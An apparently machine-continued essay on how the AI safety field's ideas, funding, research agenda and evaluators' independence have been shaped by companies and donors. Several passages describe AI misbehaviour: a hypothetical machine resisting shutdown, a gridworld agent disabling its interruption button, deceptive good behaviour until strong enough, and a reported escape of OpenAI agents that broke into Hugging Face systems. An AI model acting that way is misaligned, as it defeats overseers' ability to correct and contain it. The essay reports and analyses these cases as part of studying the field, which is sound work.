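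The third explanation is that different people joined the field. It fits the interviews well, because the specialists disagreed about what they were trying to prevent. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 per cent and worried more about extreme inequality. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that ignored social and legal rules would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions. Someone who joined with one of these concerns hasn't necessarily retreated from an earlier belief in extinction.

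McLean looked for people with diverse opinions, so the numbers don't measure how common each view is in the field. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. With only one round of interviews, we also can't separate people who changed their minds from people who always thought this way. Adam Gleave, who runs the nonprofit FAR AI, shared the criticism of abstract argument, while warning that the field could go too far in the other direction. His view is some evidence against employers being responsible for the turn against abstract argument, because in that case it should be rare among people who don't work for AI companies.

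Each explanation therefore accounts for a different part of the change. Most of the change in 2016 came from newcomers who expected AI to progress more gradually and were writing for a sceptical profession. Much of the later move from theory to testing was due to language models. Pressure from institutions probably had most effect on what people wrote in public. David Krueger told McLean that the field was still too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. Working for a company may also have had slower effects, which are easier to find in what researchers choose to study than in a list of their opinions.

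### Results and omissions

The milder description let researchers test the off-switch problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by researchers at DeepMind, introduced a set of simple computer games, including one on "safe interruptibility". In this game, an agent has to cross a small grid to reach a goal, but an interruption sometimes stops it on the way. It can detour to press a button that disables the interruption. A safe agent leaves the button alone, even though pressing it would earn more reward. The researchers tried two standard learning algorithms. Both learned to collect the visible reward but failed on problems of this kind, as the researchers had expected, because neither was designed to handle them.

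The theory also improved with *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 conference paper from Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, which cites the MIRI paper and studies a solution that MIRI had doubted. The robot in the game doesn't know how much a person would value its planned action. Suppose the action is equally likely to gain 10 points or lose 6. If the robot acts at once, it can expect 2 points, and if it switches itself off, it gets nothing. If it waits and lets the person decide, it can expect 5, because the person will allow the good action and stop the bad one. The robot therefore does best by letting the person control the switch, provided that the person judges well.

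Soares and colleagues had already described how this kind of uncertainty might fail. Programmers might tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The machine could discover that drugs work well, and it would then resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it is uncertain about what satisfies people but not about the faulty instruction to maximise satisfaction. Unlike a story about paperclips told to an angry audience, the model let the two groups disagree about a specific assumption, which was whether the robot's uncertainty extends to its own instructions.

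University teachers also gained material they could teach. Simon Fraser University's *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, a set of course notes, starts with the paperclip machine, says that many people find such ideas "more science-fiction than science", and moves on to the cleaning robot. Students who would have dismissed the subject learn some of it. But they may also conclude that the robot has replaced the earlier worry, when Amodei and colleagues said only that people could discuss accidents without raising that worry.

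The cleaning robot example omitted some important parts of the risk. In 2010 the most frightening feature of an unsafe AI was that it might deliberately behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. A robot that hides a mess from its own camera is only cheating at its job, and its owner can find the mess. The word "accident" also implies a mistake that better designers could avoid, so it directs attention away from the decision to build the system. John Evans would call this a move from thick to thin debate. The older stories were still useful to people who ran tests. Bernardi told McLean that they had led to a kind of testing that safety standards would not otherwise have included.

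The translated problem also covers only whether an AI would resist being shut down. Ben Cottier, another of the 17 interviewees, wanted more research on how to shut down a dangerous system quickly, because engineers design data centres to keep running through power cuts and other failures. A perfectly corrigible AI would not solve that problem. Nor would it settle who has the right to order a shutdown when the company running the system wants to keep it on.

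## Who decides what AI safety researchers study?

Ben Cottier wanted research on shutting down a dangerous AI system quickly. Researchers will do this work only if they have heard of the problem, think it is important, and can find a salary, a supervisor and enough computing power. In the 2000s advocates had to supply nearly all of this themselves. AI companies now have far more computing power than anyone else in the field and pay much better than universities, so we should expect them to have more say over what researchers study.

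### A community with its own questions

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed often met people who worried about AI catastrophe. In 2022, when she was a researcher at Princeton, Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, began giving large sums to their work. Ahmed and four colleagues first looked at who received the money. Some recipients were computer science professors who used their grants to take a semester off teaching. Ahmed said in the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) that these professors thought of the money as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it.

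*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) describes how the AI safety community produces and spreads what it regards as knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues examined career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. In their summary for a talk at Princeton's centre for technology policy, they described a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims".

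Career websites and online forums can determine what people study well before they join a laboratory. The careers website 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, advised readers to choose problems that were important, tractable and neglected, and said AI safety was all three. Its job board then listed places to work on the problem, including OpenAI and Anthropic. On the forums, as Ahmed explained in Overthink's *Episode 101*, people quickly built on each other's unreviewed posts. Forecasts narrow the choice further, because a ten-year project looks pointless to anyone who expects superhuman AI in three years. Prizes narrow it more directly, because their sponsors choose a question and pay for answers.

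Moral conviction becomes a problem if it leads researchers to accept weak evidence, or if those who conclude that the danger is small lose their standing. Conviction alone is not a defect. Cancer researchers have strong feelings about cancer, and people don't generally trust their trials less because of it. We can't determine from a description of how ideas spread whether either problem has occurred. McLean's interviews are some evidence against the worst version of the second problem, since they included safety specialists who rejected the AI takeover story and still worked in the field. Ahmed herself found most of the people she interviewed earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists.

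The law professor Kevin Frazier quoted her paper but described the AI safety community more favorably. In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (2024), he pointed out that people in the community come from many countries and professions, and that some of them build AI for a living and would lose from strict regulation. He thought this made it hard to dismiss them as insular. But people from different countries and professions can read the same forum and take the same career advice, so they may still have similar opinions.

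Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. The editors told Hendrix that several of the contributions had been hard to publish because earlier reviewers thought they were too negative or generalised too much about people in computing. The contributors therefore reviewed one another's work. That was reasonable, but safety researchers give much the same reason for having built their own forums.

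### What they lost by avoiding peer review

Speed is the main argument for the forums. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it is unlikely to be hostile to the field.) Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center adds that people who expect human-level AI within two years don't want to spend time writing papers. When David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, their reasons included already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, not knowing how to write a machine-learning paper, and nobody wanting to write one.

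Peer review in computer science also works poorly. Reviewers are unpaid, and so many have ChatGPT do the work that a major conference has condemned the practice. Machine-learning researchers of every kind post their papers online before review. Adam Gleave says people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. The forums should therefore be compared with peer review as it works now, rather than with an ideal version of it.

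Even a bad reviewer, though, may be a stranger who doesn't share the writer's assumptions, and the safety community has fewer such reviewers. Its members often live near each other, date each other and get money from the same few funders. To join the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must first win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Academics who study language complain that newcomers from the safety world reinvent existing methods. Transformer also quotes a warning from researchers who compared studies of "scheming" AI with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. They thought a small group who expected to find rogue behaviour might read too much into what their models did, as the ape researchers had with their animals.

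Some insiders had asked for changes much earlier. *Democratising Risk*, a post on the effective altruists' own forum, called for academically credible work, more disciplines and funding for critics.

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that safety research needs stricter checking than other AI research. A system that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time would be excellent in most applications, but the remaining 0.1 per cent might include a catastrophe. For a pilot study, Navaie read ten alignment papers and looked for an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the main claim. None of the papers cited any of these, although nine included a proper discussion of their limitations. Only one person read the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie didn't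 apply the same test to other AI papers, so we can't conclude that safety research is worse on this measure.

A 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence defends scientific caution, although its writer thinks that caution could be fatal. The post compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they are true. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, and scientists took about eighty years to reach a consensus. There may not be that much time with AI. In 2025 an experiment by the testing organisation METR found that AI tools slowed programmers down slightly. When METR tried again with newer tools, the design no longer worked, because programmers dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI. The writer still wants policy to rest on established science, and expects that looser standards would sooner lead to bans on vaccines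 than to sensible AI laws.

### Companies get the attention

Safety papers from AI companies are now much better known than those from universities. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half the credit.

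Across all the generative AI papers, not only those on safety, company papers averaged 78 citations each and university papers 22. For their safety papers alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. But the universities together wrote about twice as many safety papers as the companies, before the adjustment for shared authorship.

The companies' safety research was mostly about aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risky uses, and found few papers from either group:

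| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Errors of fact or code | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |

In a keyword search, papers on all the risky areas covered made up 4 per cent of the companies' output and 6 per cent of the universities'. Such a search will miss some relevant work, but the gap is too small to blame the neglect on companies alone. Companies and universities differed more in which subjects they studied. Misinformation took up about three times as large a share of university research as of company research, whereas companies gave twice as large a share to errors of fact and code. Customers complain about those errors, so a company has a commercial reason to fix them.

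Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial motives and the philosophy of existential risk, which treats the model itself as the source of danger. If they are right, advocates have had considerable influence over what gets studied, because companies with much larger budgets are working on versions of the advocates' questions. Researchers who study bias and other harms to users lost influence, and company papers on that subject were cited far less than university papers.

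Evidence on AI research in general shows a similar pattern. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) identified the funders of about 49,800 conference papers from their acknowledgements. The share with industry funding rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022, the last year of data. Between 2018 and 2022, 12 per cent of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with public or charitable funding and 2 per cent of those with no funding. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite each other, but only by about 2 per cent extra. An earlier study listed in *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) found that papers from industrial teams were more likely to be highly cited.

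None of this proves that companies control what others study. A citation shows that another researcher noticed a paper, perhaps to use its method or to criticize it. A few famous papers can also dominate the totals. Strauss and colleagues' data omit about 13,000 citations of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, nearly three-quarters as many as they counted for all of OpenAI's other work. To demonstrate control, we would need to find researchers who wanted to study one thing but studied another because of a company.

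### Safety and ethics researchers rarely work together

Universities have not brought safety and ethics researchers together to make up for the companies' lack of interest in bias. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups write papers together. They took about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then built a network of co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They used co-authorship rather than citations because writing a paper with someone is clearer evidence of working together.

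Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp, either AI safety or AI ethics. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of five or fewer shared papers. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was 21.5 per cent. The two camps are separated, but less than the term "schism" that Roytburg and Miller use suggests. More than half of the researchers in the network had published work that matched both the safety and the ethics keywords.

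Contact across the whole network seems to run through a few people, whichever camp they belong to. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest routes between the safety and ethics camps. With shuffled labels the figure was still 53 per cent, so most of this concentration has little to do with the split between the camps. Nor is it explained just by some authors having many more links than others, because the figure fell to 38 per cent when Roytburg and Miller rewired the network at random but kept each author's number of links the same.

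Roytburg and Miller trace the separation to two complaints. One is the familiar objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. The other, from safety researchers, is that demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes in how engineers train a model. If both complaints are sincere, the shared political conversations that Harding and Kirk-Giannini hope for will require the two groups to find problems on which each needs the other. For example, Roytburg and Miller suggest using the tools that safety researchers developed for looking inside models to find out where a model's biases come from.

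### How companies steer research without giving orders

Computing power limits what outsiders can study. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model on a handful of specialised chips. In 2025, according to Transformer, a leading model needed more than 100,000 of them and hundreds of millions of dollars. A professor can download a model such as Llama or DeepSeek and study its inner workings, but can't repeat the training of the most advanced models to see when a dangerous behaviour appeared. Krueger says many researchers feel they must join a company to work on the best models. That belief affects careers even where it is wrong, and some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

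Outsiders also lack data about use, because companies seldom share their records of users' conversations and of incidents. This helps explain why universities publish so little on how chatbots persuade people or make them dependent. The companies have the data but also publish little on these subjects, and Strauss and colleagues suggest that they fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

Salaries draw people towards the companies' questions. A doctoral student in computer science earns about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Employees may arrive with their own ideas, and Hilton recalls having plenty of freedom at OpenAI, where he worked from 2018 to 2023. He suspects that such freedom is harder to get now. Another former employee, speaking anonymously, told Transformer that a large group of policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering. "It definitely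 shapes what projects people are even willing to take on," he said. Citation counts can't provide this kind of evidence, though this is one person's account.

Mentors have a similar influence over beginners. Applications to MATS, which pairs young researchers with experienced ones, rose about twentyfold in three years, and it now admits almost as small a share of applicants as Harvard. People competing for those places will learn which subjects the mentors like. One favourite has been mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for it misguided and blames "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who work on the subject themselves, gave a more ordinary explanation of why academics joined in: "Students need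 advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its own work on it. A company can therefore make a subject more or less popular among people it has never employed, but only if students and professors go along with it.

### Choosing the tests

Whoever designs a popular benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models, also influences what other researchers try to improve. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether the safety movement's benchmarks measured anything different from general ability, and found that many were poor guides to safety. The researchers were part of the movement themselves. Most worked at the Center for AI Safety, and one, Gabriel Mukobi, had started Stanford's AI safety student group two years before.

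Researchers took 26 chat models and combined each one's scores on twelve ordinary tests, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a single measure of ability. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This measure accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. The researchers then ranked the models by ability and by their score on each safety test, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is identical, and one near zero means the rankings are unrelated.

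MT-Bench, which tests how well a model holds a conversation, had a 79 per cent correlation with ability. The correlation was 62 per cent for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers. Researchers used both to measure alignment, but the scores mostly reflected how capable the models were. The same was true of many other safety tests. A company could train a larger model, watch its "safety" scores rise and announce progress on safety without having done any safety research, a practice Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

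A researcher who fears an AI takeover might reply that neither of these tests measures that risk. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, and people like clever answers. If a model becomes safer as it becomes more capable, that is also good news, but nobody needs a safety team to bring it about, and money for safety would do more good elsewhere. Ren and colleagues asked the makers of new safety tests to report how closely scores correlate with general ability. They warned that a low correlation doesn't make a test good, since the test may still measure nothing useful.

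By 2026 critics had turned to whether the tests measure harm to people at all. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Several interviewees, including technical researchers, said that the usual tests reduce a complicated harm to one convenient number. Most researchers agreed that studies of real people would help, but technical researchers valued them less than others did, and many respondents lacked the time, money or participants to run them. About 71 per cent of the sample worked in universities and many had attended the same conference, so the survey is weak evidence of opinion inside companies.

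Bo and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong when researchers don't test their assumptions on users. Researchers spent years building methods for AI systems to explain their decisions, assuming that explanations would help people use the systems well. When other researchers tested this with actual users, they found that explanations could make people trust the system too much and make worse decisions.

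### What universities added

Universities are better placed to provide several research methods, including experiments on users. Academics also developed much of the mathematics behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley formalized the off-switch problem so that other researchers could debate it precisely. Most of the people who measured the field's habits in the studies above also work at universities, and an AI company has little reason to pay for research into which subjects it avoids.

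Universities also made the subject respectable. Saphra, who is at Harvard, says academics used to be suspicious of alignment researchers, as you would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science. This respectability helps because most Americans trust scientists to act in the public interest, and a legislator can cite a peer-reviewed paper more easily than a post on LessWrong. Even so, a research group can lose its place at a university, as the Future of Humanity Institute did at Oxford in 2024.

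Academic freedom also has limits. Doctoral students usually work on something their supervisor cares about, and the editors of Ahmed's special issue found that computing venues discouraged strong criticism of the field. But a professor who decides to study how chatbots affect lonely teenagers doesn't need a communications department to approve the paper. The professor's students may later take that interest, and their training in studying people, to a company that has the records they need.

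## Can a field stay independent when the industry it studies pays for it?

Funding, employment and access can each make researchers less independent of AI companies, and protection against one does little about the others. A professor who can publish without a company's approval may still want its money, and the professor's students may want jobs there. Anyone who wants to test an AI model before its release needs permission from the company that built it, so a charity that refuses company money may still never see one. A company's employee may use unreleased models every day but not be free to describe them.

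### Pressure without orders

Funders seldom need to ask for a particular result, because researchers learn which proposals they like to fund. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article about AI safety money, quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small project that built tools for safety work. After the field's largest foundation turned down his request for a million dollars, he described the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He was speaking as a disappointed applicant, and a foundation that never refused anyone would waste a lot of money. But people who hear such stories have good reason to propose what the foundation already likes.

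Funders can also stop giving. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their operators, reported about $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It kept going by spending its savings. Nothing suggests that a donor was punishing it, and accountants often record a multi-year grant in a single year. Still, an organisation with such uneven income will think carefully before annoying its main donor.

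Company employees have shares to protect as well as salaries, and they know without a manager telling them that a colleague's alarming paper could lower the share price. Someone with $5 million of stock loses $500,000 when the price falls by 10 per cent, whether the cause is such a paper or a rival's new model.

Hiring may matter more than pressure on current employees. A company that recruits people who already think it is right to build powerful AI carefully doesn't have to change their minds. In February 2026, nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* That was more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Many people at these conferences work for, or donate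 to, the nonprofits that examine AI companies. Some of them will want jobs at Anthropic, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism of it.

Outside testers also depend on companies for access, which a company can withdraw whenever it likes. A tester who writes a harsh report on one model may not get to see the next one early. Testers may therefore choose milder words, or look mainly for dangers the company is already willing to discuss.

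Access to companies' models also requires secrecy. METR, the testing organisation that grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies would be unlikely to share their models without such rules. But the rules also prevent a worried tester from asking most colleagues for a second opinion or warning the public.

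### Coefficient Giving and Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still by far the largest donor to AI safety, but estimates of its share differ. It accounts for about 73 per cent of the grant money listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* for 2025, or $400 million out of roughly $550 million. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts its share at 30 to 40 per cent, based on about $336 million since 2017. That sum is close to the one Campos and Schiff gave for the years up to 2023, so it is probably out of date. The newsletter also calls $37.8 billion roughly seven times $336 million, when it is more than a hundred times as much. The higher share is more believable for recent years, though the bulletin may miss donors who do not publicise their grants.

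The foundation's grants reach many of the groups that inform the public about AI, including Transformer and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million from Coefficient in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient has also begun to create organisations by looking for gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them. This gives it direct power to set the field's agenda, and only a few dozen grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety. The foundation acknowledged the problem in October 2025, when it appealed for more funders, who could "correct our blind spots and make new bets".

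Several of the foundation's people have close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the foundation, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had written long reports on AI risk for the foundation, moved there later that year. Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer.

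In early 2025 Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those shares will one day pay for research on Anthropic. But as the company went public in November 2026, Moskovitz said that it and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", which doesn't sound like an attempt to protect an investment. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has also said that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports.

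Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given about $150 million since 2019. He is the main funder of SaferAI, the nonprofit Campos founded.

SaferAI grades AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear safety. Anthropic consistently comes first, and an Anthropic researcher sits on the advisory board and comments on the grading method. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's grade three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which an investor funding the ratings would not want. The arrangement still looks like a serious conflict of interest, and readers have to trust that Anthropic would come first if someone else funded SaferAI.

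### What would one per cent of the pledge buy?

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which were worth about $112 billion at that price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). In its stock-market filing, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled on recipients or dates (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Most of their shares are also locked up for up to a year.

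Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5 per cent of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. In *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, Rao (2026) connects the announcement with growing public hostility to AI. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary, so Anthropic controls it for now. Anthropic also matches shares that employees give to charity, up to three for one. About half the staff take part, and their gifts and the matching shares might be worth $76 billion at $95 a share.

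Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety. Much of it may go to global health or animal welfare, and at least one co-founder plans to give to a savings scheme for American children. But the sums are so large that even a tiny fraction would matter. The table shows what one per cent of the founders' pledge would be worth, including if the share price halved.

| Share price | Founders' pledge | One per cent | Spread over ten years |
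|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (offer price) | $112 billion | $1.12 billion | $112 million a year |
| $41.50 | $56 billion | $560 million | $56 million a year |

At the offer price, one per cent is worth about twice what all donors gave to AI safety in 2025 and about 60 per cent of the estimated $1.8 billion for 2026. At half that price, it is worth about the same as the 2025 total and about 30 per cent of the 2026 estimate.

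These comparisons overstate the power that one per cent of the pledge would give the founders, because they set a single gift against a year's spending. Spread over ten years, the gift would be worth $112 million a year, just over a quarter of what Coefficient gave in 2025. To match the whole field's 2025 funding every year for a decade, the founders would need to give about 5 per cent of the pledge, or 10 per cent if the share price halved. They already care about AI safety and could easily decide to give that much.

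A fall of that size would not be surprising, given how fast the pledge has grown. In March 2026, Transformer put it at $37.8 billion, using the company's latest private valuation. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). A nonprofit that hired staff based on November's figure could end up with half the money it had planned for.

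TNW warns that the budget for checking AI companies would then shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger. That would be true if the price fell because the company was losing money and cutting its safety staff, but there would be less to worry about if it fell because investors had learned that AI was progressing more slowly than they thought.

Testers with such donors would also have a fairly small stake in the share price, but they could lose much more by offending the donors. Suppose a group gets $20 million a year from Anthropic's shareholders, who give the same number of shares each year. If the group's report lowered the share price by 10 per cent, the group would lose $2 million. If the report offended the donors and they stopped giving, it would lose all $20 million.

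### METR refuses money but needs permission

METR has gone further than most to avoid this problem. It has never accepted money from AI companies. Its head, Beth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that it was open to gifts from their less senior employees, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from anyone who works at a leading AI company. Its listed donors include some from well outside the AI safety world, such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and its first very large grant came through a funding project housed at TED, the conference organisation.

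The separation isn't complete. METR thanks Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations, and it uses a lot of free computing from the companies whose models it studies. Its staff also come from a small community, and include Ajeya Cotra, who used to work on AI risk at Open Philanthropy. But no single donor appears able to close METR down, which is true of few AI safety groups.

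METR has had less success freeing itself from the need for permission. It tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR later insisted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should call this work an audit. It had not had enough access for a proper evaluation, and the companies had made no formal promise to use the results.

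The terms have improved since then. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR sent participating companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, but did not ask for their approval. It also let companies drop out quietly and removed some supporting details without marking each cut. METR says that it relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design. Letting companies drop out quietly is the more worrying concession, because if those with the most to hide can leave without readers knowing, the report will give too favorable a picture of the industry. METR presumably judged, perhaps rightly, that no company would join otherwise.

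In July 2026 some of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, spent six days on OpenAI's premises with two METR researchers, and they published a joint account. METR now lists Greenblatt among its staff. Coefficient had given Redwood $36.6 million in November 2025, so Redwood could investigate without depending on OpenAI for income.

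OpenAI let outsiders examine an embarrassing failure and publish what they learned, which is about as good as voluntary access gets. But it chose the investigators and could have chosen not to invite any. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter checks, describes the general situation: "Evaluators depend on company goodwill". It proposes that auditors' access and funding be secure regardless of what they find.

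### Evidence from medicine, food and computer science

Medicine has the best evidence that research funding is linked to findings. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies reported favourable results about 27 per cent more often and drew favourable conclusions about 34 per cent more often. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. A company can get better results without falsifying anything, by comparing its drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

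The evidence on nutrition is more mixed. In 2007 Lenard Lesser and colleagues examined 206 articles about soft drinks, juice and milk. Of the experiments without industry money, 37 per cent reached conclusions unfavourable to the product, compared with none of those funded entirely by industry. A broader review by Nicholas Chartres and colleagues in 2016 found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance.

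Many computer scientists have ties to industry. For *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla looked up AI professors at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto. They could trace the funding of 83, and 48 (58 per cent) had received money from large technology companies at some point in their careers. But this count includes student fellowships from long ago, and it doesn't show whether the professors with ties reached different conclusions from the others.

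None of this proves that AI safety research is biased. Reviewers of drug studies can compare many trials of similar products under different sponsors, but very few groups have tested the same unreleased AI model. The incentives also differ, because a drug company that sponsors a trial wants its product to succeed, while most AI safety money has come from people who think AI is dangerous. Their influence might push researchers towards alarming results, which make the cause look urgent. Donors who fear AI but also own AI shares could push in either direction.

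The medical evidence does make it unwise to rely on researchers' good character, since most of the doctors who ran those trials were presumably honest. A fairer test for AI safety would be to follow similar organisations for several years and see whether those that called for binding limits on AI companies raised less money than those that didn't. Even then, someone would have to rule out that the groups that raised less had done worse work.

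### What the donors can say for themselves

Tallinn can point out that he has supported people who want to stop the work of companies he has invested in. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI training two years after he invested in Anthropic.

Protest groups have done less well. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal alone is poor evidence of that, because a foundation may think protests don't work. Transformer expects Anthropic's newly rich employees to pass over PauseAI and MIRI too, along with groups at the other extreme that want less regulation. If so, each donor may have good reasons, but the field would still tilt towards groups that help companies build AI more safely and away from groups that want them to stop.

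Donors can also reply that for a long time nobody else was offering money. Berger argues that philanthropy can pay for safeguards before governments are ready, and that companies should not regulate themselves. He is largely right about the past. Other funding now seems to be available, judging by METR's list of donors, at least for a famous organisation whose work is easy to explain. A new group studying an awkward question may still find that Coefficient is the only foundation willing to consider its proposal.

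Critics who have no dealings with companies often cannot check their claims. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations so far have not covered companies' live internal systems, so the evaluators could not easily tell whether the safeguards worked. This is a strong argument for cooperating with companies, though not for letting them set all the terms.

Some evaluators think refusing payment is a mistake. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in larger, well-established industries. If nobody could charge for testing, only groups with generous donors could afford to do it, and the donors would decide how much testing happened. But an evaluator who depends on fees has to worry about losing the client, so payment works best when the client has to hire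 an evaluator.

### Disclosure, access rights and public money

The easiest remedy is to make researchers declare their interests, as universities already do. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* requires researchers to report certain financial interests, and MIT then decides whether the conflict can be managed or must be eliminated. The policy also states that a conflict does not imply wrongdoing, which probably makes researchers more willing to report one.

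AI safety nonprofits mostly write their own rules. METR and Apollo have published theirs, and Epoch AI, which accepts money from AI companies, names everyone who gives it $70,000 or more. In March 2026 Transformer found no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI. Such policies would be easy to write and would help readers judge a report, but they would not give its writers other sources of funding.

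Anthropic's revised safety framework of February 2026 requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits most likely to do the reviewing. Counting these donations as a financial interest could disqualify the reviewers that employees most want to support, while not counting them would leave the most likely conflict of interest outside the rule.

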